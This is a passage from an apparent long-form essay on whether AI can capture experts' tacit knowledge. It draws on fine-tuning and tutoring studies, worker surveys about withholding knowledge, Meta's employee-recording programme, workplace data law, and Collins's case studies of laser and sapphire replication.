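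The remaining errors are also hard to interpret. Some may come from cases on which two investors would disagree, and others from cues missing from the document. Nobody can tell how close 84.7% is to the highest achievable accuracy without knowing how often investors agree with one another.

The firms also have a stake in the result. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, the service the team used for training. Bridgewater's own version of the report, *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, describes the fund's goal as an "artificial investor" that matches or exceeds its human experts across everything they do. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the figures come from the firms' own evaluation and that both have an interest in selling their product.

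It is unclear whether the advantage will last. Thinking Machines reports that GPT 5.4 cost 43% more than GPT 5.2 but was only marginally more accurate, and infers that newer models are not improving quickly at these tasks. This is weak evidence of a trend, and the comparison leaves out stronger models released since. A stronger model might do better from instructions alone, especially at finding boilerplate. But The Decoder suggests that some of what the investors consider interesting is peculiar to Bridgewater and has never been public. If so, any model would need to get it from the firm.

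### Rules drawn from tutors' replies

Fine-tuning stores what a model learns in its numerical weights, where a new employee cannot read it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could study experts' behaviour and write down their method for others to use.

One experiment used excerpts from real maths tutoring sessions with children in the first five years of school, each ending with a pupil's mistake. In one excerpt, the tutor says that Mike has four cookies and eats three, and the pupil answers that he has ten left. The original tutor, a novice, praised the attempt and awarded a point for it. An earlier research team had asked expert teachers how they would have replied, and one suggested drawing the four cookies and erasing three.

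Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these excerpts, with both replies, to the language model GPT-4o and asked it to set out the experts' thinking as a series of steps. It produced eight steps for the tutor to follow: identify the mistake, acknowledge the pupil's effort, explain the concept, ask probing questions, give an example, encourage another attempt, check understanding and end with praise.

The researchers compared these steps with a framework that the earlier team had built from interviews with four expert tutors. In that framework, the tutor works out the type of error, chooses a strategy and identifies the strategy's purpose, with about ten options listed for each of the last two. The researchers also had GPT-4o write a set of steps without giving it any excerpts, to find out how much it had already learned about tutoring.

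They then recruited 500 people online who had never tutored maths, and kept results from the 456 who followed the instructions and passed an attention check. Each received one set of guidance or none, saw three example replies by experts and wrote replies to five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers compared the average with the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

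| Guidance given to the novices | Average shortfall against experts, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Steps written by GPT-4o without the excerpts | 0.48 |
| Three steps drawn from the excerpts | 0.46 |
| Framework from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Eight steps drawn from the excerpts | −0.09 |

Novices who used the eight steps scored about as well as the experts and roughly half a point better than novices who used the interview framework. When the researchers required GPT-4o to produce exactly three steps, to match the framework, this advantage disappeared.

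The eight steps and the framework differed mainly in caring, by 0.82 points. The difference in usefulness was too small to distinguish from chance. The eight steps tell tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of replies from novices who used them opened with a phrase such as "Good try", compared with about 40% of replies from novices who used the steps written without excerpts.

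Cho and colleagues interpret the result as support for Polanyi's claim that experts know more than they can tell. But "start by praising the effort" is easy to say, and the interview framework did mention encouragement, as one option among many. GPT-4o mostly found something the experts did regularly but had not emphasised. That is still valuable, since a system that studied the claims clerk's files might notice that she always rings claimants who use a certain broker, a habit she could have described but never thought to mention. The result is weaker evidence that a model can put into words what an expert cannot.

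In a second experiment, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself. It scored about as well overall with general tips from a college's training page for tutors as with the steps drawn from experts. Its replies scored higher on caring with the general tips, and 0.4 points higher on usefulness with the experts' steps. The excerpts therefore seem to have given the model information about correcting maths mistakes that general advice about kindness lacks.

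The result also depended on the model. When Cho and colleagues repeated this second experiment with Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, the steps drawn from the excerpts did no better than no guidance. With the more capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, those steps did better than the interview framework, but not clearly better than steps the same model wrote without the excerpts. These models may already have known most of what the experts' replies could teach them, since people have published a great deal about teaching arithmetic but would not have published as much about the work of one insurer's brokers.

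In the second experiment, the experts' own replies scored only about 0.04 points above those of GPT-4o with no guidance, which suggests that the scoring misses some of what makes them experts. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies and broadly agreed with GPT-4o on the overall order, with a correlation of 0.71 (1 is perfect agreement), but agreed less closely on usefulness, at 0.54. No pupils took part, so it is not known whether the higher-scoring replies would have helped a child learn more.

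### Separating what can be checked, stated and learned

Both studies compared examples with only a few attempts to put the knowledge into words, and a better attempt might have closed the gap. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to find everything that could usefully be stated before measuring what remained.

They assembled 2.8 million texts and 42 prediction tasks from seven fields. They did not ask anyone to rate the texts but used decisions that people had made anyway, such as which papers a conference accepted and which stories readers voted for. This makes the study the closest of the three to pure inference. Spangher and colleagues divide what makes people prefer one text to another into three components, leaving aside noise and purely personal taste:

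- **The verifiable component** is what a computer program can check, such as whether a change to some software makes a failing test pass.
- **The articulable component** is what someone can state as a criterion for a language model to apply, such as whether every step in a proof is justified.
- **The tacit component** is what a model trained directly on the texts and decisions can predict beyond the other two.

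To measure them, the researchers built three predictors for each task. The first used only programs, the second used programs and stated criteria, and the third, which they call the full model, was a fine-tuned language model. They scored each predictor by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

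For stories on a Reddit writing forum, the programs scored 0.609, the stated criteria raised this to 0.665, and the full model scored 0.792. The full model was therefore 0.292 above chance. Programs alone account for 37% of that amount and stated criteria for another 19%. The remaining 43% or so is the tacit share, which in general is

(full model − stated criteria) ÷ (full model − 0.5).

The table applies this formula to the scores that Spangher and colleagues report. It uses the programs' scores where the programs alone did better than the stated criteria.

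| Field | Share of the predictable preference that only the full model captured |
|---|---|
| Programming | Accepted software changes 28%; accepted answers 12%; answers awarded a bounty 8%; votes for answers 8%; competition solutions about 0% |
| Mathematics | Votes for answers 26%; answers awarded a bounty 10%; accepted answers 8%; competition solutions 5% |
| Law and policy | Public comments that led to a rule change 15%; comments that received a response 12% |
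| Academic papers | Citations 42%; acceptance by a conference 39%; selection for special presentation 36%* |
| Journalism | Engagement on Twitter 32%; most-read articles 14%*; press releases that journalists took up 9%*; homepage placement 5% |
| Fiction | Votes for stories 43%; follower numbers 34%; acceptance by a publisher 16%; selection for a best-of list 0% |
| Humour | Newspaper contest results 19%; votes for jokes 15%; jokes picked by a television show's staff 13%*; jokes removed by moderators 4% |

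\* Criteria that the search did not find might account for the whole share.

The table omits tasks on which no predictor clearly beat chance. It also omits two tasks in which the researchers pooled moderators' decisions from several forums, because pooling makes the stated criteria look weaker than they are. The figure for accepted software changes is provisional.

Half of the listed tasks have a tacit share of 13% or less. Jokes were easier to explain than the researchers had expected, but stated criteria did not account for about two-fifths of what the full model could predict about academic papers.

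### Are the criteria missing or the knowledge tacit?

A large share would mean little if the search for criteria had been poor. Spangher and colleagues used four automated methods. In one, they gave a language model some texts with their outcomes and asked it for criteria that would explain the outcomes. In the story task, raising the number of criteria from 8 to 144 improved the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimate that it would level off at 0.668.

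They also borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If many of the criteria proposed in the last round of a search are new, there are probably many left to find. Let μ be the proportion that are new and *G* the improvement the search has produced. If the search finds the most useful criteria first, the undiscovered ones can add at most *G* × μ/(1 − μ). For instance, if half of the last round's proposals are new, the undiscovered criteria can add at most as much improvement as the search has already produced.

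For the four tasks with an asterisk, this limit is high enough that undiscovered criteria could close the gap. But in the story task, to close the gap, a single missing criterion would have to add at least 22 times as much as the most productive round of the search did.

The full model could also score higher than it should by using features unrelated to quality, like the dashboard light in de Haan and colleagues' driving example. An answer on a mathematics website, for instance, may get more votes because it appeared first. The researchers listed such features for 13 tasks and removed their influence from the full model's scores. After the strictest correction, the full model remained ahead of the stated criteria in only three tasks: votes for stories (0.737 against 0.665), citations of papers (0.773 against 0.724) and public comments on regulations, where the margin was within the noise.

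This correction is probably too severe, because if longer stories are also better, removing the influence of length removes some real quality too. The other ten results are therefore inconclusive. But for conference acceptance, the irrelevant features alone predicted the decisions better than the stated criteria did, so the 39% in the table is not reliable. Story votes and citations provide the strongest evidence that training on decisions captures something that a long list of criteria does not.

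To find out what that might be, two people read the 50 texts in each task on which the full model and the criteria disagreed most. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. These are easy to name but hard to define. New ideas are particularly hard to recognise for a judge that reads a single text, because whether an idea is new depends on what everyone else has written. The full model may be better at recognising them because it has trained on thousands of texts from the same field.

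The tacit share was larger for popular votes than for selections by experts, and it tended to increase with the number of people involved in a decision (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). This would be expected if part of the gap were collective tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, though other differences between the tasks might explain the pattern.

When the full model's pick from a group of papers differed from the pick based on the stated criteria, people's actual choice, measured by citations, matched the full model's pick 4.4 times as often as it matched the other. For stories, the ratio was 1.5 to 1. Training a writing system only on stated criteria could therefore move it away from what readers like.

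Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the gap is tacit knowledge as people have it. No expert wrote criteria specifically for the study, and a language model applied all the criteria. If the model cannot recognise an elegant proof, "elegant" will fail as a criterion even though mathematicians could use the word with each other and be understood. None of the other models the researchers tried as judges did better, but none was a leading commercial model. A more capable judge might apply the same criteria more successfully, and some of the gap would then count as articulable.

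### Agreement and good judgement

In all three studies, the models learned from people's recorded choices, and in the first and third they were also scored on how well they matched those choices. A model could therefore score well by copying a mistake. If a dispute over Greenland later caused markets to fall, Bridgewater's test would still count "irrelevant" as the correct answer for the article that mentioned it. To find out whether the investors' taste is good, the firm would have to compare their choices with what happened afterwards. Citations have a similar weakness, because they measure attention as well as merit.

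The tasks also suit inference unusually well, because most of what the expert considers is in the text the model reads. Where it wasn't, the researchers sometimes had to leave cases out. Cho and colleagues discarded 158 of their 280 test excerpts because the last few messages did not reveal the original maths problem. An insurer cannot discard the claims that its clerk settles by telephone, and good results on complete records are weak evidence of how well a model would handle those claims.

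Experts' standards also change. Bridgewater's team tested its model on documents held back from training, which shows that the model can handle new documents, but not that it could keep up if the investors' interests changed. After a financial crisis, they might start to care about small banks they had ignored for years. The model would go on discarding articles about these banks until somebody gave it new examples. The firm would need to keep some investors sorting documents by hand, if only to notice such changes.

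## Asking experts, and whether they will tell

Bridgewater's investors put part of their judgement into words when their firm needed it. Other experts may be unable to explain their judgement, or they may be able to but prefer not to. Researchers have worked on the first problem for half a century. The second has become more serious now that an employer can turn an employee's explanations into software that does part of her job.

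### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

In the 1970s and 1980s, many AI researchers built expert systems, programs that applied if-then rules obtained from human specialists. MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, had about 500 rules. Under one rule, if a bacterium was rod-shaped, did not retain Gram's stain and lived without oxygen, this was suggestive evidence for the genus *Bacteroides*, with a strength of 0.6 out of 1.

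A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote the answers as rules and ran them on old cases. The specialist then looked at the mistakes and tried to explain what the program had missed. This could take years. A new rule might interfere with earlier ones, and somebody had to revise the set whenever practice changed. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who led much of this work, argued in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) that a program's power comes mainly from the knowledge it contains and less from its method of reasoning. If so, the field could advance only as fast as the interviews did. Researchers called this limit the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

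Learning from examples offered a way round the difficulty of getting experts to state what they know. Michalski and Chilausky (1980), in *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples*, compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. They wrote one set with a plant pathologist, and a program derived the other from about 300 diagnosed plants. On new plants, the pathologist's rules put the right disease first about 72% of the time and the program's rules about 98%. The pathologist knew more than his rules contained, but the program also depended on experts, because somebody who understood plants had to choose which features to record.

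Language models have been trained on the textbooks that MYCIN's builders had to translate into rules by hand. They still lack knowledge that nobody has published, and an interviewer trying to collect it depends on how well people can describe their own thinking.

### When people misreport their reasons

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people are often wrong about why they made a judgement. In one experiment, shoppers picked which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, they thought was best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. They explained their choice by the knit or feel of the fabric. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

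Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by consulting a general theory of what makes someone prefer one thing to another. As evidence, they pointed out that outsiders who only heard a description of an experiment tended to give the same explanations as the participants. A language model has been trained on an enormous number of ordinary explanations, so it can probably predict what the claims clerk will say when asked why she doubted a file. If her answer is drawn from those same common explanations, an AI interviewer learns little by asking her.

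In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) challenged the stockings experiment, suggesting that shoppers may have inspected the pairs from left to right and kept preferring the latest pair when they could find no difference. A shopper who did this would have been right to deny that she cared about position. Also, many of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson discussed were designed so that few people would think of the true cause, so they tell us less about experts at their normal work.

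Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can usually report what they were paying attention to, what they were planning and what had happened to them before. An interviewer therefore learns more by asking the clerk what she was looking at when she reached for the phone than by asking why she was suspicious. An AI interviewer with access to the files could also test her answer. If she mentions the date on the second form, it can check whether that date predicts which claims she questioned.

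### Cognitive task analysis

Psychologists and training specialists have developed a family of interview methods that try to get past these difficulties, known as cognitive task analysis. Clark, Feldon and colleagues (2008), in a handbook chapter called *Cognitive Task Analysis*, describe five stages that most versions share. For the clerk, they might go as follows:

1. The analyst reads the claims manual, learns the vocabulary and picks several clerks with a record of good results.
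2. The analyst works out what kinds of knowledge the job needs, such as a sequence of actions, a set of decisions or a way of classifying claims.
3. Each clerk lists the main steps, and the analyst goes back through them to ask what she does, what she looks at, what else she considered and what a beginner would get wrong. Another technique is to take one difficult claim, reconstruct it minute by minute and ask what she would have done if a detail had been different.
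4. The analyst writes up each interview, asks the clerk to correct it and merges the accounts, taking disagreements back to the clerks.
5. The analyst turns the result into whatever the employer needs, such as a training course or a program, and tests it.

Without such prompting, experts leave out a great deal. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills*, Sullivan and colleagues (2014) filmed three surgeons teaching how to open an emergency airway through the front of the neck. The researchers compared the lessons with a list of 46 steps compiled from interviews with surgeons. On average, the teachers omitted 51% of the actions, 71% of the clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action, rather than just naming it, only 13% of the time. In later interviews, the same surgeons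 described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% after the interviewer's questions.

The questions recovered a good part of what was missing, but a third of the list was still missing afterward. The true shortfall may be larger, because a list made from interviews cannot include a step that no surgeon could put into words. The percentages are also rough, since there were only three teachers.

Interviewing more people helps because they forget different things. In an experiment by Chao and Salvendy (1994), six expert programmers worked through difficult faults while the researchers recorded what they did. Even with their notes, individual programmers could report no more than 41% of their diagnostic actions, 53% of their debugging actions and 29% of their interpretations. When the researchers combined all six accounts, these figures rose to 87%, 88% and 62%. This gives an AI an advantage, because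 it can interview a whole department and compare the answers. But combining accounts works only for knowledge that several people share. If only one clerk deals with a certain broker, nobody else can fill in what she forgets.

### AI interviewers

Cognitive task analysis is slow because a trained analyst has to conduct every interview. A language model could conduct the interviews and also find out whom to interview. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, using a common office problem, a table of data that nobody has documented. An AI agent, a program that decides its own next steps, began with the table's name, its column headings and a chart of who reports to whom. It had to work out what each column meant and how the firm might use the data.

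Each simulated company started with one person who knew everything about the table. The facts then spread among colleagues like a disease, except that people became less likely to pass a fact on over time, so some employees ended up knowing several facts and others none. The agent could not see who was friendly with whom. It started with junior staff to avoid bothering their managers, and if someone mentioned a colleague who might know more, it went to that colleague next. After each reply, it rewrote its description of the table and scored it from 0 to 10, with a lower score for guesses. It then listed the gaps and decided whether to keep talking to the same person.

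In 864 simulations, the agent recovered the complete description 94.9% of the time. It could do this even without reaching the original specialist, because enough of the facts had already spread to others.

Zuin and colleagues also used language models to play the employees. The knowledge consisted of facts about columns that one employee could pass to another in words. In Collins's terms it was relational, and the simulation contained no equivalent of the clerk's hunch. The simulated employees also had no deadlines and no jobs to lose. The result is good evidence that an agent can efficiently search an organisation for facts that people are able and willing to state, but it doesn't show how many real employees would be able or willing to state them.

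Real people talk to AI interviewers when it suits them. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment in which a recruitment company randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an AI or a human interviewer. Human recruiters then decided whom to hire. Applicants who spoke to the AI received 12% more job offers, and 17% more of them were still in the job after a month. When the company let some applicants choose, 78% picked the AI. These results suggest that AI interviewers can already get useful answers from thousands of people. But job applicants gain by talking, whereas an experienced employee may lose by explaining how she does her job.

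### What workers keep back

In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) tested whether people share less once they know that AI systems can learn from records of their work. The March 2026 revision, summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, describes a study of 971 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to complete surveys.

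Half of the participants, chosen at random, watched a video explaining that developers can train AI on records of workers' behaviour, including their answers to this survey. The others watched a similar video that did not mention such training. The researchers then offered everyone a $10 bonus for permission to use the survey data they had already provided. Among those told about training, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. Those told about training were also less willing to take part in future surveys at their existing wage.

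People gave up money by refusing, so their refusals are better evidence than stated intentions. But the refusals concern survey answers, and people who already sell their answers online may not be typical. A clerk deciding whether to explain her methods to her employer has far more than $10 at stake, so she might guard them more closely or be afraid to refuse.

The fuller draft of September 2025, based on 1,039 full-time workers in the United States, describes the knowledge they think they could withhold. Cullen and colleagues asked about knowledge that an employer would lose if the worker left because it isn't in manuals, training materials or even email and chat records. More than 80% of workers said they had at least some such knowledge in communication, project management, data analysis and dealing with clients, and at least 40% said they had a lot. People may overestimate how hard they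 would be to replace, so these figures are better read as a measure of what workers believe.

Workers also think they can control how much of this knowledge their employer sees. They can document less, take a conversation off the company's chat system or avoid monitored tools. About 59% in the 2025 sample said their private emails and chats contained information relevant to their work, and 60% said the same of what they had typed into AI tools on personal accounts. While 70% believed that their employer monitored their communications, only 35% reported audio recording and 26% screen recording, so many employers would have the clerk's emails but not her phone calls.

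In that draft, the video on AI training raised an index of reluctance to share by 35%. The index combined five things a worker might refuse to do, such as write detailed documentation or accept more monitoring, and only one of the five differed clearly between the groups when taken alone. Workers who saw the video were also more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitored systems, but that difference could have been due to chance.

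### Who should own the record of work?

Cullen and colleagues built a mathematical model of workers' decisions to hold back knowledge. In the model, a firm employs several workers over two periods. In the first period, each worker chooses how much of her knowledge to reveal as she works, and the firm trains an AI system on records of the work. In the second, the firm bargains with each worker over her pay, and both sides know what the system could produce in her place.

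Suppose a worker produces 100 in each period, and she and the firm split the gain from employing her equally. Without AI, her post would produce nothing if left empty, so the gain is 100 and her pay is 50. If the AI system can produce 60 in her place, the gain is 40 and her pay falls to 20. In general, when the firm owns the data, her pay in the second period is γ × max(θ − α, 0), where θ is what she produces, α is what the AI would produce and γ is her share of the gain.

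A worker who foresees this may reveal less in the first period, even if doing so lowers her output and takes some effort. In the extreme case, holding back has no downside for her and she reveals nothing. The firm then loses the first period's output and gets no AI system in return. Everyone ends up worse off than if the technology had not existed, so a firm might sometimes gain by promising not to train on its workers' data.

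The next table applies the model to three workers with identical skills, all assumed to reveal everything they know. A record of any one of them is enough to train the system.

| Who controls the data | Pay per worker if the AI produces 60 per post | Pay per worker if the AI produces 120 per post |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody collects it | 50 | 50 |
| The firm | 20 | 0 |
| Each worker separately | 20 | 0 |
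| The workers jointly | 50 | 60 |

When each worker owns her own data, she no longer has a reason to hold back, because revealing more can't lower her pay. But separate ownership doesn't help these three workers share in the gains. If one of them refuses to sell, the firm can train an equally good system on the other two workers' data, so she gains nothing by refusing. If the workers bargain jointly, a refusal leaves the firm with no data, and they can claim half of everything that they and the AI produce.

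In the 2025 survey, about two-thirds of workers liked the idea of individual ownership (the draft gives both 64% and 70%) and 46% liked collective ownership, although individual ownership benefits workers less in the model. The 2026 version still favours collective bargaining.

The argument depends on the assumption that one worker's data can stand in for another's. This is realistic for a common skill such as calming an angry customer, but less so for the dispersed knowledge that Hayek described. If only one clerk knows which brokers need chasing, the firm cannot buy that information from her colleagues, so the right to sell it would be worth something to her. The model also leaves out quarrels among the workers, the best of whom might object to an equal share.

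### Meta's recording programme

In April 2026, Meta began to collect records of this kind from its own staff. It told US employees that it was installing software called the Model Capability Initiative on their work computers. The software would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots, according to Roytburg (2026) in Fortune. It covered hundreds of websites, including Google, GitHub and Slack, according to an analysis published by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

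Meta wanted the data to train AI agents to do office tasks on a computer. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) quotes an internal announcement saying that AI models were good at research and coding but still lacked basic skills, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. According to Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026), a spokesperson said the company would not use the recordings to assess employees' performance.

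Using a dropdown menu requires very little expert judgement, and nearly every employee can do it. In terms of the economists' model, the workers' data were close to perfect substitutes, so one person's refusal would have made little difference. But the same recordings could contain more than Meta was asking for. A log of the clerk's computer would include the order in which she opened documents and the sentences she deleted before sending a letter, and both might show traces of her suspicion.

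Employees could not opt out at first, and many were angry. Some feared that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Others feared that they were helping to build their own replacements. Meta was preparing to lay off around 10% of its workforce at the time, according to TechRadar's *Meta is logging employees’ keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents*. Staff handed out flyers and nicknamed the recording icon the "Eye of Sauron". By early June, more than 1,500 had signed a petition against the programme, and Meta had made some concessions. It let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. The petition later passed 1,800 signatures.

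Meta stopped the recording later that month for a different reason. An engineer had discovered that people across the company could open the collected data, which reportedly included private conversations. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported the halt on 22 June. The programme was still suspended in mid-September, but Meta had not cancelled it and said that participation would be optional if it returned.

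Nobody outside Meta knows how much its models learned from the recordings. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI* reports two statements from July that are hard to reconcile. A manager said that Meta had not used the data to train its latest models, while the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, reportedly told a staff meeting that the data had been more useful than expected. We can therefore learn about consent from this case, but almost nothing about whether keystrokes reveal tacit knowledge. Meta's staff also understand AI training unusually well. In the 2025 survey by Cullen and colleagues, fewer than one worker in ten correctly answered all three questions about the role of human data in building AI, so a similar programme elsewhere might have met less resistance, at least at first.

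### Would a more capable interviewer get further?

A superintelligent interviewer should learn much more than a human analyst from experts who are willing to talk. It could read every old file before asking a question, choose the cases that would teach it most and notice when two clerks contradicted each other. If a clerk could not describe the cue she relied on, it could show her pairs of claims that differed in one detail and ask which she trusted less. It would still be limited by her time, her memory and the cues that a written case does not reproduce, such as a voice on the telephone.

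Refusal is different because people who refuse are often right about their own interests. A patient and likeable interviewer might win over people who are merely shy or busy. But in the study by Cullen and colleagues, an accurate explanation of how AI learns from workers made people less willing to share. An honest interviewer has to give roughly that explanation when the clerk asks what will happen to her answers, and being more intelligent does not make it more reassuring.

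Better terms might persuade more experts to share what they know. Even in the informed group, 59% accepted $10 for their data, and some of the others would presumably have accepted a higher offer. *Incentives for Digital Twins* (2025) considers a worker who could train an AI copy of herself. The copy might help her produce better work faster, but it might also replace her or reduce what she can charge. She has a reason to cooperate if she controls the copy and shares in what it earns. A one-off payment is less attractive if she expects to lose her job as a result, and a promise that she will keep it is hard to rely on, because neither side can usually commit to employment years ahead. This is also an assumption of the economists' model. A more skilled interviewer cannot solve that problem, because the worker's doubt is about what her employer will do.

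The interviewer might also ask her colleagues, if they know the same things, much as the simulated agent recovered facts without the specialist. In the economists' model, holding back also becomes less worthwhile as others reveal more, since the AI will have learned most of it anyway. Individuals could therefore quickly stop resisting sharing a common skill once a few people cooperate. Resistance is likely to last longer where workers act together or where only one person has the knowledge.

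An employer could instead infer what it wants to know from records of people's work. Workers who don't know about this have no reason to hold back. Even if the clerk keeps her reasons to herself, she cannot easily hide her decisions, because making them is her job. A system fine-tuned on such decisions, as Bridgewater's was, could reproduce part of her judgement without her help.

If a claims clerk starts discussing doubtful claims over lunch instead of by email, a model trained on her emails cannot become as accurate at predicting her decisions. A superintelligence might notice that her decisions are better than her notes can explain and conclude that she is keeping something back, but it might still be unable to work out what. A large organisation would also find it hard to keep the training secret for long, and employees who discover that they have unknowingly been training a model may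 share less afterwards, even with people who ask openly.

### What law and consent require

In the United States, the law leaves most of these choices to employers. According to TechRadar, companies generally only have to tell staff that they are monitoring them. Cullen and colleagues add that employees usually have no explicit rights over data generated by their work, and that state privacy laws often protect consumers but exclude employment. The firm normally owns the copyright in whatever an employee writes as part of the job. Legislators designed that rule for reports and drawings, before records of how employees made them were useful. Cullen and colleagues also cite a 2024 OECD survey in which 75% of US firms collected data by monitoring workers, and 90% of those firms did not let workers opt out.

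European law is stricter. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an employer needs a legal basis for processing personal data, must tell people what it is for and may not freely reuse it for an incompatible purpose. European data protection authorities say employees can seldom refuse their employer freely, so their consent often does not count as a legal basis. An employer that wanted to mine old emails for its clerks' methods would usually have to show that it had a legitimate interest, that it needed the data and that the staff's rights did not outweigh its interest. Doing so covertly would rarely be lawful. The EU's AI Act also prohibits systems that infer employees' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons, so an employer could not use one simply to detect a clerk's unspoken doubts.

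The clerk also cannot consent for everyone who appears in her records. Her calls and letters contain claimants' medical histories and family quarrels, so a firm that trains a model on them has to consider those people's rights too.

Workers have had some success with collective agreements. In 2023, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA won contract terms that barred studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent. In Germany, an elected works council has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. Either arrangement can slow a company down, but it can also give employees a reason to share their knowledge, because they can first negotiate how the company will use it.

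## Laboratory and manual skill: case studies and trials

People who build instruments or lay bricks often leave no record of their work except the finished object, whereas a claims clerk's decisions are kept on file even if her reasons aren't. Written instructions for manual work may also omit the detail that makes it succeed. Sociologists of science began to study such omissions in the 1970s by following scientists who were trying to copy one another's equipment.

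### Copying a laser

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how British scientists learned to build the TEA laser, a powerful new gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had first run one in 1968 and announced it early in 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed their scientists, and later those at the five North American laboratories that had helped them.

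Somebody who had already built the simplest version of the laser could make another in a few days. But Collins met nobody who had got a laser to work from written sources alone, although several had tried. One group built what seemed to them an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up.

The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. A single visit was often not enough, and the visitors had to go back or phone after their first attempt failed. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

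Collins described one of the missing details many years later, in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. The circuit diagram shows a capacitor connected to an electrode, but not how far apart the two should be. People who had only the diagram stood the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the connecting wire so long that its inductance, which resists sudden changes in current, stopped the laser from working. People who had visited another laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor up near the electrode, so they built one too.

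Builders could also take too much care. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that it had to follow them very precisely, and found the job impossible. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that a conversation between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

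Scientists avoided such conversations partly because they were competing. They let visitors look round and answered their questions, but did not volunteer information the visitors had not asked for. One told Collins that he gave "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

This was a small study of a new technique, and Collins acknowledged that he had picked a case in which tacit knowledge would be easy to see. He did not claim that documents could never be enough. A British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version, so people could invent the laser independently. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but one American laboratory that used it began by telephoning the people who wrote it.

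The instruction to keep the wire short is easy to give once somebody knows it matters, and a superintelligence that understood electrical circuits might have worked it out from the diagram. The banister-rail electrodes would have been harder to infer. One of the laser's developers told Collins that he had four theories of how it worked and that they contradicted one another. Nobody could have told a visitor how precise the electrodes had to be, because nobody knew until somebody tried rough ones.

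### Measuring sapphire

Western laboratories took far longer to repeat a Russian measurement of sapphire. A crystal's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly vibrations die away in it, and designers of gravitational wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q. For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported values for sapphire of up to 400 million at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow could not get above about 50 million, and some Western scientists began to doubt the Russian figures.

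*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how the Glasgow group caught up. Some of its members spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and one of the Russians, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow group spent three more weeks on a crystal that Checkhov had left behind, hung it in twenty different ways and reached only about 20 million. Checkhov then checked his notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said. He returned with another one in the summer of 1999, and after a week that included 90 hours in the laboratory, the group measured more than 100 million. By September, a member of the Glasgow group had repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

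The difficulty is that the thread holding the crystal can absorb its vibrations. Braginsky's group had published advice to coat the thread with a film of fat where it touched the crystal, but could not say exactly how much to use. Checkhov sometimes greased a thread by running it across the bridge of his nose. He used a much shorter thread than the Glasgow group, which made it less likely to pick up the crystal's vibrations. He also settled for a poorer vacuum on trial runs, which halved the time spent pumping out the air. Above all, he was patient. When several runs gave the same value, the Glasgow physicists had tended to accept it after a morning, but Checkhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days.

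Collins lists five kinds of knowledge that scientists can pick up by working together:

- **Concealed knowledge**, which one side keeps back or a journal has no room to print.
- **Mismatched salience**, where each side attends to different variables, so the expert does not mention what the learner does not think to ask.
- **Ostensive knowledge**, which people can show or point to but cannot convey in words or pictures.
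- **Unrecognised knowledge**, such as a habit that matters although neither side has noticed it.
- **Uncognizable knowledge**, such as the ability to form acceptable sentences in one's own language, which people acquire without knowing how they do it.

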